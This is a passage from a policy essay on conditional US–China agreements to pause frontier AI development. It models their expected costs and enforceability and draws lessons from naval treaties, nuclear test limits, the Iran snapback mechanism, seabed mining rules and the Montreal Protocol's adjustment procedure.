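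Two-thirds of the expected saving comes from the case in which danger is 20 years away, and only a fifteenth from the case in which it is 2 years away. The choice therefore depends heavily on the forecast. The table also includes one person who is sure the danger will come within a year and another who is sure it will come in 2040.

| When the danger arrives | What waiting saves | Highest acceptable *q* if *H* is 100 | Highest acceptable *q* if *H* is 1,000 |
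|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 or 20 years, equally likely | 10 units | 10% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1 unit | 1% | 0.1% |
| 14 years | 14 units | 14% | 1.4% |

Someone who expects AI to reach the agreed threshold in 2027 gains almost nothing by delaying restrictions until then. They might still support a conditional agreement as a concession to those who won't sign anything stricter.

The example overstates the saving from a conditional agreement because it assumes the agreement costs nothing before the trigger. If declaring chips and admitting testers cost a tenth of a unit a year, the saving would fall from 10 units to 9. A government that regards its data centres as military secrets would put the cost much higher. Investors might also hold back once they expected a pause, so some of the cost of the cap would come before it took effect.

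In another respect, the example understates the value of a conditional agreement, because it assumes that an immediate cap is also available. If no government will sign an immediate cap, the alternative is no agreement. Even a conditional agreement that fails half the time is then worth having, provided it does not make the parties complacent enough to do less than they would without it.

### What each side believes about *q* and *H*

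People who want restrictions now tend to think *H* is enormous. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation minuscule compared with those of doing too little. Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, and compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again.

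In the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, the risk of an AI takeover was about 35 percentage points higher with racing ahead than with an American slowdown without China. If a takeover were as bad as a thousand years of the cap, the expected harm from failing to slow down would be 350 units, and *q* would have to stay below 3%. Most people who take the risk seriously would consider a takeover far worse than a thousand years of the cap.

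On the other side, some people think *H* is smaller, and some think the loss from the cap is more than one unit a year. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that AI is best understood as a normal technology unless a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and that no milestone reached in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If society has time to adapt, missing the trigger by a few months is not a catastrophe. Amodei objects mainly to the cap itself. He thinks that a pause would give up great benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that companies can build AI safely.

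People disagree just as much about *q*, and there is less evidence about it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) denies that companies will always agree more easily to a conditional pause than to an outright one. A company that makes a conditional promise must later act on ambiguous evidence, including evidence about how its rivals will behave, and companies rarely do that. Irving was writing about companies that might pause alone, but the point also applies to governments, which are no better at acting on a disputed test score.

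The value of *q* could also be negative. In the 20-year case, the parties to an immediate cap would have accepted its limits for two decades without seeing the danger, and might well have abandoned it before it was needed. A conditional agreement would impose those limits only when the reason for them was evident. This is the best argument for waiting, and it is strongest for those who expect the danger late. It has little force if the danger is due in 2027, because support for a cap would not have time to erode in a year.

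### Signing before anyone knows who will lose

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explained in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) why people with opposed interests can sometimes agree on a rule. The longer a rule will last and the more cases it covers, the harder it is for anyone to predict how it will affect them. Each person then has a reason to choose a rule they could tolerate whatever position they end up in.

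Oran Young drew on this idea in studying international regimes, the institutions through which states manage a shared problem. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) asks why states succeed in building such institutions for some environmental problems but not for similar ones. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) distinguishes the *veil of uncertainty* from the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. Rawls imagined people who do not know their role in society. Behind the veil of uncertainty, states know who they are but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time.

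Two states with equally capable AI would be the least able to predict which of them would be ahead when AI reached the agreed threshold. A pause that favoured the leader might help or hurt either of them, so both would have reason to want one that treated leader and follower alike.

American AI companies lead Chinese ones by some months, so both governments can work out roughly how a pause in 2027 would affect them. Officials in Washington can see that it would stop American companies when their lead is greatest, and those in Beijing that it might keep China in second place.

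US and Chinese public statements sound like those of governments that already know how the rule would affect them. On 8 September, Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for talks, one of which was that the two sides distinguish a genuine security threat from mere technological competition. A state that is behind would naturally ask for this if it suspected that a safety rule was meant to keep it behind.

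The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the two governments build on that condition by defining now what kind of threat would require them to slow down later. They would start with a narrow definition and could widen it over time. A narrow start makes sense when the governments already have some idea of who would benefit from a restriction, because it covers fewer cases in which one side would clearly gain.

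Neither government yet knows whose model will escape control first, or how far the damage would spread. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably sees an American company, rushing out a model under competitive pressure, as the most likely source of such a disaster. If so, China has a reason to accept a strict rule because it expects the rule to restrain American companies. Knowing whom a rule will restrain can therefore help an agreement when the state that is behind fears the leader's mistakes more than the leader's success.

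### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

Political scientists have long argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for many years, since each can later punish the other for cheating. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) showed that a long future can also delay cooperation, because states must first agree on which deal to enforce.

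In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both deals are better than none, but each state prefers a different one. Each holds out, paying the cost of having no agreement, until one gives in. If the deal will last for decades, the better version is worth decades of extra benefit, and a state that cares about those decades will hold out longer for it. When neither state gives in at once, the average wait in years is

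*D* / [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)].

Here *D* is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses every year without a deal, and *r* is the rate at which both discount the future. In one of Fearon's illustrations, each state loses five times what they are arguing over every year without a deal (*D* = 1, *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 5). The average wait is then one year at a discount rate of 10% a year and five years at 2%. The model also has quicker outcomes, so a low discount rate makes a long standoff possible but not certain.

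Brennan and Buchanan expected a lasting rule to make agreement easier, but Fearon expects it to make agreement harder. Fearon, unlike Brennan and Buchanan, assumes that states know which deal favours them, which is closer to the position of the United States and China in 2026. In Fearon's account, agreement is harder still when neither state knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each holds out to show that it can wait.

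Fearon also finds that states agree sooner when the benefits of a deal will last only a short time. A one-year pause that lapses unless renewed should therefore be easier to negotiate than an open-ended one. Starting the restrictions later may have the opposite effect. In Fearon's model, states give in because every year without a deal hurts them. Before the trigger, a state without a conditional agreement has lost almost nothing, so it can hold out until the danger is near. Such an agreement is attractive because states give up little at first, but this also removes much of the pressure to conclude it.

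States also have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't think they could enforce. Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The undefined "guardrails" of November fit this description, but they could just as easily be undefined because the two governments had only just begun talks.

### When the promise falls due

Even if the two governments sign, they must still want to keep the agreement when AI reaches the trigger. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it is the best choice when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out. A standard example is a government that announces it will never build flood defences for houses on a flood plain, because it wants people to build elsewhere. The government means this at the time, but if people build there anyway, it will come under pressure to protect them.

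A promise to pause AI has the same weakness. A government gives up little by making it in 2026. When the pause has to begin, the leading state has just acquired AI that can do AI research, and by stopping it may give up more than it has gained from AI so far. It may also have a new leader who never wanted the agreement.

Fearon's model shows how much this matters. A state keeps its side of the deal if

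*r* × Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)],

where *a* is the state's yearly gain from cheating while the other complies, *z* its yearly gain from the deal, *c* its yearly cost once cooperation collapses, and Δ the time before the other state can detect the cheating and respond. Take *z* as 0.5, *c* as 1 and the discount rate as 10%. If cheating brings 2 units a year, the deal survives even if detection takes almost seven years. If cheating brings 50 units a year, the other state must detect it and respond in less than four months. A conditional agreement can therefore be perfectly sound on the day the parties sign it and unenforceable on the day it takes effect, without either having lied.

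The balance of power may also shift between the signing of the agreement and the start of its restrictions. Fearon finds that lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break the deal, and that states demand new terms when their relative power changes. Some international regimes schedule regular renegotiation for this reason. Doing so would help keep an AI agreement in line with the parties' interests, but they would have to bargain again each time.

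### Is there time to negotiate?

Critics object that treaties take years. If the forecast by Lifland and colleagues for 2027 is correct, an AI treaty that took as long as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would come several years too late.

This objection also applies to an immediate ban, which governments would have to negotiate too. A conditional agreement raises *q* only if it takes longer to write than a ban, which it probably does, because the parties must also agree on tests and on who judges the results.

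Supporters reply that because negotiations are slow, they should start before the trigger is reached. This is convincing for the agreement's terms, since officials could settle which data centres are covered, what inspectors may see and which tests matter while nobody is yet obliged to stop. If a crisis then left leaders only weeks to make an interim deal, they could work from the agreed text. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for domestic preparation. It thinks the US government could already order American companies to slow down with little notice, but that preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

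A draft agreement is not binding. For anyone who expects the trigger to be reached in 2027, the most useful result of early talks would be a short text that two leaders could sign in an emergency, along with some inspections already under way. A full treaty is realistic only if the trigger comes later, as Erdil expects.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would have the United States pause AI research first, as soon as possible, and negotiate during the pause. This would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary in any case. Pausing first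 would give negotiators the time they lack, but the United States would have to stop before China had promised anything, which Bessent had ruled out in September.

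## What happened when earlier treaties used triggers and thresholds?

For about a century, governments have tied treaty duties to measured quantities, deadlines and the behaviour of other countries. Each of the five cases below tested a mechanism that a pause on AI would need, though none is a close match for such a pause.

### Battleship limits that rose when others built

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets. Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause, let a government add tonnage if it felt threatened by new ships built by a country outside the treaty. It had to tell the other two governments how much it would add and why, and they could then add in proportion. The New Zealand archive Papers Past reproduces the article's text.

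Britain used the escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. The United States followed, and by early September Japan had announced that it would keep 15,598 tons of submarines and 11,059 tons of destroyers above its own limits, according to Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*. Nobody had broken the treaty, as the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) pointed out. Britain had acted on its own opinion of its needs, and within about seven weeks three navies had raised their limits.

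The next naval treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, had two escalator clauses, which some naval historians confuse. One was in Article 4, which limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches (New Zealand General Assembly, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1936). The limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five powers that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept 14 by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan, one of the five, declined on 27 March, as Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1937), and the limit rose.

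This trigger required no inspection or judgement, only a date and a yes or no from Tokyo, but it still affected the parties unequally. The historian Matthew Wright explains in a 2018 article for the naval history site Navy General Board that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. Japan would not reveal its answer early, so Britain ordered 14-inch guns for three more ships. The United States, on a different schedule, could still switch to 16-inch guns for the ships it was about to build. An AI rule that changed on a fixed day would likewise affect a company that had just committed its chips to a long training run differently from a rival that had not.

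The other escalator clause, Article 25, applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought any ship that broke the treaty's limits. Each party could then depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required, but it first had to notify the others, give its reasons and consult them for three months.

By early 1938 Britain and the United States suspected that Japan was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit, but they could not prove it. On 8 March the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wrote in a telegram to London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, and that Japan's refusal to give any information was what really affected American security (Hull 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*). Britain likewise argued in its note that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct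 because Japan would not deny them. Japanese naval circles replied that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy (*Navy Strength*, Papers Past).

After three months of talks, the parties agreed on 30 June 1938 to a new limit of 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that the new tonnage was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on (Hansard (1938)). The United States had wanted no upper limit. Britain, whose docks could not hold the widest ships, said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being.

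The suspicion was correct. In November 1937, Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons. Wright notes that the British and Americans had expected at least 43,000 tons.

In this episode, Britain and the United States counted silence as evidence, which is a useful precedent for a capability trigger. They could not have waited for proof, because the only state that could supply it had strong reasons to withhold it. An AI agreement could adopt the same presumption in writing, so that a state that refused testing would be treated as having crossed the threshold. But the presumption was easier for the naval powers to apply because it allowed them to build what they already wanted to build. They would have demanded much stronger evidence if it had required them to stop building.

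### A nuclear test limit that nobody could measure to everyone's satisfaction

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 on arrival, but the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted overnight on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored all three levels. The highest interfered least with American weapons, and it did not come from any analysis of danger.

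The limit was to apply only from 31 March 1976. Before then, the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit, and a director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied the data for the next generation of strategic weapons. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. When states know a threshold and its starting date in advance, they have a reason to rush through whatever it will soon forbid.

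After that came fourteen years of argument about measurement. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, and stations abroad record how large they are. Seismologists average the readings into a magnitude *M*, then work back to the yield *q* in kilotons with a formula of the form

*M* = *a* + *b* log *q* + *c*.

They get *a* and *b* from past explosions of known yield. The last term, *c*, corrects for the rock beneath the test site. American seismologists had derived the formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that carries waves well, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger from far away than an equal one in Nevada. The Americans had known about this kind of error since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300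 kilotons.

Small errors in the correction *c* become large errors in estimated yield because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose that *b* is 0.75 and the right correction is 0.4 of a magnitude unit, but officials apply only 0.2. A 150-kiloton test would then be estimated at about 277 kilotons. Something like this happened in 1977, when a panel advising the US Air Force accepted that the formula needed correcting but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

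The accusers thought even this correction was too generous. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons look compliant. The strongest evidence against this view comes from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which reported in May 1988 that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests did when seismologists measured them the same way. If a state tests right at the limit, about half its tests will read slightly above it.

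The invented treaty, with its trigger at a score above 160 out of 200, has the same problem. A model that completes 78% of the test jobs on average would have an average score of 156, but by luck it would score above 160 more than one time in five. Over four quarterly tests, it would have about a 60% chance of doing so at least once. The test ban's drafters anticipated this problem and allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, in a provision that officials called the "whoops" clause. The clause did not stop the accusations, because the parties had not agreed how to tell a slight breach from a misreading.

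Better data would have settled much of the dispute, and the treaty provided for it. Each side was to give the other the true yields of two tests at each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the US Senate held back from ratifying partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. Without the data, no one could measure them more accurately. The two sides finally exchanged the data in June 1988. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this problem by making calibration a standing obligation. For example, each side could run the agreed tests on the other's older models years before a result could require anyone to stop.

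The solution was to measure the explosions at close range. The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and instruments time how fast the spreading shock wave crushes it. American officials called this a direct measurement. Van der Vink and Paine object that CORRTEX, like seismic measurement, infers the yield from the movement of the surrounding rock, and that an error of one metre in the cable's position can shift the result by 50 kilotons. In August 1988 the two countries tested both methods on an American explosion in Nevada, with Soviet scientists present. CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was above the limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140, which they said was the planned yield. The State Department declared the test compliant.

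A new protocol, agreed in June 1990, let each side measure the other's tests if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The measuring side could use CORRTEX or a similar method at the test site, and seismic stations inside the other's territory. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine think the measurement problem was largely a pretext. In their account, the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want a complete test ban, and an endless technical argument about the 150-kiloton limit helped them avoid one. They quote a former Pentagon official who said that colleagues saw the drawbacks of CORRTEX as advantages because it could not be used to verify a complete ban. Their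 paper is openly hostile to both administrations, but the record supports them on the important question of accuracy. The Office of Technology Assessment had found that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate as CORRTEX, and officials who attacked this finding produced no technical evidence against it when Congress asked. Better measurement will not settle a dispute about a threshold if one side wants to prolong it.

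The same 1988 report outlined a more gradual way to use thresholds. The two countries could begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, which existing stations could monitor well, and build a network able to monitor a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons. They would lower the limit as the network was shown to work. Neither government took up the idea.

### A test ban with 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear test explosions of any size. It takes effect only after ratification by all 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors for power or research. The drafters reasoned, soundly enough, that a ban that left out a country able to build a bomb would be worth little to the others.

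India, which was on the list, announced before the text was finished that it would not sign, and complained that the clause was an attempt to force it to join. India, Pakistan and North Korea have still not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, adding to the number of holdouts. If the treaty misses its target date, the states that have ratified it may meet to discuss how to speed up ratification. They have met many times, but they cannot remove a state from the list.

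The treaty has still had some effect. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear explosion. A preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. On-site inspections, the most intrusive part of the treaty, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

An AI agreement between the United States and China would unavoidably give each country a veto at the start, since neither would stop without the other. Each additional country whose signature is required would gain bargaining power, and those that care least about the agreement could hold out longest. It would be safer to let two states begin and bring in the rest by offering access to chips or models. The monitoring network is also a good precedent because it shows that states can set up and pay for much of the checking before they agree to be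 bound by the result.

### Iran's uranium and the reversed veto

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that centred on *breakout time*. The negotiators used this term for the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer. Before the deal, American officials thought breakout time was two to three months. They wanted to raise it to at least a year and keep it there for at least a decade.

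Inspectors can't measure breakout time directly, so the deal limited the things that determine it. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material, in the form of a gas compound. For ten years, it could enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. Enrichment percentages can be misleading because most of the work comes early. A bomb needs uranium at around 90%, but more than two-thirds of the work of reaching that level is done by 3.67%, and nearly all of it by 60%. A capability score could be misleading in the same way if the last few points before the danger took far less time than the earlier ones.

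In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. The Western negotiators needed a way to bring them back that Russia or China could not veto, so Resolution 2231 created a procedure that became known as *snapback*. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

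The deal began to collapse in May 2018, when President Trump pulled the United States out and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main nuclear limits. Snapback did not address this problem. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran waited a year, then exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment in July 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60%. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

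The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members replied that a country that had left the deal could not invoke it, and snapback did not take effect. The resolution had no provision for a participant leaving the deal.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 that they were triggering the return of UN sanctions on Iran. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and the power to restore sanctions was due to expire on 18 October. The Europeans offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted the inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes out of fifteen. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month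 extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Iran, Russia and China declared the procedure void.

The mechanism worked as designed and restored the sanctions even though two permanent members opposed it. But the sanctions did not put the uranium back under seal or lengthen the breakout time, and countries that rejected the procedure had little reason to enforce them.

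Both politics and design contributed to the end of the Iran deal, though its supporters tend to blame politics and call the design sound. The Obama administration made the deal as a political commitment, without asking for the Senate's consent, because the Senate would probably have refused. That made it quick to conclude and easy for the next president to leave. The test ban treaties had the opposite problem. An AI agreement that two leaders signed in an emergency would be as easy to leave as the Iran deal, and it would have to survive at least one American election for the pause to last.

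The reversed vote may be the most useful idea in any of these treaties. In the invented treaty, a tie on the six-member council blocks the pause, so the state in the lead can always prevent it. Under a snapback rule, a complaint by either side would start the pause after thirty days unless the council voted to stop it. The leading state could then no longer block a pause, but the state that was behind could start one whenever it liked. The Iran deal crudely discouraged this kind of misuse. States were reluctant to use snapback because doing so would probably end the agreement.

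### A deadline for rules that nobody had finished

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. It issued licences to explore before it had any rules for commercial mining. Industrial states had worried that it might never write any, so a 1994 agreement on how to apply the UN's law of the sea let them set a deadline. A country whose company intends to apply for a mining licence can ask the Authority's Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan, using the general principles and whatever rules exist.

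Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, made the request in the summer of 2021. It was sponsoring a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, that wanted to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor. The rules were not ready by the deadline of 9 July 2023, and Council members disagreed about what the clause required. Some read it as a near-automatic approval, while others thought the duty to "consider" a plan included the right to reject it. The Council set a new target of July 2025 and missed that too. The company had already turned to the United States, which has never joined the law of the sea convention. Its American subsidiary applied for a permit there in April 2025.

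The two-year rule was meant to push the Council into writing proper mining rules, because mining could otherwise go ahead without them. But some Council members wanted mining soon and others wanted a moratorium, and the deadline did not bring them closer. The rule also let Nauru, a small state that stood to earn royalties, set the timetable for more than 160 others.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake. They will be tempted to agree on a trigger now and leave the details of the pause to a committee, because the parties disagree about the details. If the trigger is met before the committee finishes, officials will be arguing about which training runs the pause covers while the runs continue. The drafters could write the triggered obligations in full before anyone signs. Failing that, they could at least avoid the seabed clause's fallback, which was permission, and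 choose a cautious one, such as a plain limit on training compute until the committee has finished.

### Why treaties more often loosen limits than impose them

Clauses that release parties from limits, like the naval escalator clauses, are common. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, and trade agreements let governments temporarily raise tariffs when imports surge. Triggers that impose new limits are harder to find.

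A state can release itself from a limit without anyone's help, as Britain did in 1936 when it decided to keep more destroyers. A trigger that imposes a limit depends on a state keeping an unwelcome promise. The consequences of a mistake also differ. Loosening a limit too early means spending some money on ships, but a government that stops development too early may believe it has given its rival the lead. Governments will therefore ask for far better evidence before stopping than Hull had in 1938.

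The triggers that do impose limits mostly tighten existing arrangements. In 2017 the international commission that manages Atlantic tuna adopted a rule for northern albacore that lowers the allowable catch when the estimated stock falls below a set level. The fishing countries already had quotas, and the rule adjusts them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer likewise lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals they have already agreed to control. Snapback restored sanctions the Security Council had imposed years before.

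This suggests a different way to draft a conditional AI agreement. In the usual version, companies can train until whoever wants to stop them proves that AI has crossed the threshold. The parties could instead write the limit on training into the agreement from the first day and suspend it a year at a time while test results stay below the threshold. While it was suspended, companies could build the same models as under the usual version. If the two governments disagreed about a test score, or one of them refused to be tested, the suspension would run out and the limit would apply without a vote. A state could still break the limit, and Iran's stockpile shows that a legal default can do little to prevent that. But the state would have to break a rule in force, whereas under the usual version it could avoid the limit by continuing to dispute the score.

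## How does the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure work, and could it be used for AI?

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which almost every country has cut its use of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits on those chemicals by a vote that binds even those that vote against, and no legislature has to ratify the change. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, because better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit on training compute too loose.

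### From expert report to binding limit

The procedure starts with expert assessments. *Article 6*, published by the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that runs the treaty), has required the parties to review the treaty's limits at least every four years since 1990. The parties must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. The three current panels cover atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of alternatives. They advise the parties but cannot change the limits themselves.

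A party can then propose a change. Under paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, every party must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can pass the change with two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change takes effect for everyone six months after the UN circulates the decision, unless the parties choose another date. It therefore usually takes at least a year for a proposal to become a binding limit.

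Suppose that 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote. A proposal supported by all 100 developing countries and 20 developed ones would fail despite having 80% of the votes, because 30 of the 50 developed countries opposed it. The rule lets either group block a change without giving any single country a veto.

The Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 2* favoured the heaviest users of the chemicals by requiring the two-thirds majority to also account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The parties replaced that requirement in 1990 with the two separate majorities.

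### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can use this vote only for an *adjustment*, which can change how much of an already listed chemical a country may make or use, by what date, and how heavily the chemical counts. To add a chemical, they need an *amendment*. They can also adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but it binds only the countries that ratify it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9*, which comes from the Protocol's parent treaty. In 1990 the parties asked for a review of this rule to speed up amendments, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*, but countries still have to ratify them.

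At a meeting in September 1997, the parties used both methods on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil. They used an adjustment to bring forward the date by which developed countries had to stop using it, apart from critical uses, from 2010 to 2005. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* contains both the old and new schedules. By the middle of 1998, the new schedule bound every country that was party to the methyl bromide rules. The parties used an amendment to ban imports of the gas from countries outside the treaty (*Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1997). The amendment did not come into force until November 1999, applied only to countries that had ratified it, and gave them another year to impose the ban.

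The best-known adjustment came ten years later and covered HCFCs, which industry had adopted as less damaging replacements for CFCs, the original ozone-destroying refrigerants. Under the old schedule, developing countries could increase their use of HCFCs until 2015 and did not have to stop until 2040. In September 2007 the parties moved that deadline to 2030 and added cuts along the way. The US government had submitted one of the six proposals considered, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*. The agency expected the change to reduce HCFC emissions between 2010 and 2040 by 47% compared with the old commitments, and developing countries' emissions by about 58%.

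The parties reached that deal by consensus. In return, developing countries got a commitment, recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, that the treaty's Multilateral Fund would have enough money to cover the agreed extra costs of the faster schedule. The fund pays for developing countries to switch to other chemicals.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added HFCs, which had replaced HCFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so no earlier list included them and the parties needed an amendment to control them. For most developed countries, the limits in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* fall from 90% of a baseline in 2019 to 20% in 2034. China accepted the amendment in 2021 and the United States ratified it in 2022. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the HFC schedule by adjustment. Governments ratify once for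 each new group of chemicals, and the parties can then revise that group's schedule as often as they like.

### How the sums work

The Protocol does not limit most chemicals one by one. It puts them in groups and gives each chemical a weight, its *ozone-depleting potential*, which compares the damage done by a tonne of it with the damage done by a tonne of CFC-11. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* gives the formula. For each group, a country's calculated level is

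*L* = *t*₁*w*₁ + *t*₂*w*₂ + …,

where *t* is the tonnage of each chemical and *w* its weight. A country that uses 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0), 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (0.8) and 1,000 tonnes of CFC-115 (0.6) has a level of 10,000 + 4,000 + 600, or 14,600 weighted tonnes. Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. If the limit is half of that, the country can decide for itself which of the three to cut.

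Changing a weight can therefore change what a country has to do, even if the percentage limit stays the same. In an invented group of two chemicals, A has a weight of 1.0 and B has a weight of 0.5. A country used 1,000 tonnes of each in the baseline year, which makes 1,500 weighted tonnes, and its limit is half of that, or 750. It plans to stop using A and use 1,400 tonnes of B, which counts as 700. The parties then learn that B does more harm than they thought and raise its weight to 0.8. The baseline rises to 1,800 and the limit to 900, but the 1,400 tonnes of B now count as 1,120. The country must cut its planned use of B to at most 1,125 tonnes.

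Changing a chemical's weight makes a country's required cuts easier or harder to meet only if the chemical shares a group with others. In 1995 the parties lowered methyl bromide's weight from 0.7 to 0.6, but it was the only chemical in its group, so every country's baseline and current use fell by the same proportion and the required percentage cuts became no easier or harder to meet.

A new schedule has a more obvious effect. The table shows how the 2007 change would affect a hypothetical developing country that used an average of 1,000 weighted tonnes of HCFCs a year in 2009 and 2010 and would otherwise have reached 1,500 by 2015.

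| Year | Limit under the old schedule | Limit after the 2007 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None | 1,000 |
| 2015 | None | 900 |
| 2020 | 1,500 | 650 |
| 2025 | 1,500 | 325 |
| 2030 | 1,500 | An average of 25 until 2040, for servicing old equipment |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 |

Adjustments can also loosen limits a little. In 2007 the parties reserved that last allowance for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners. They have since extended it to fire-protection equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and a medical spray for burns.

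### A threshold that decides which duties apply

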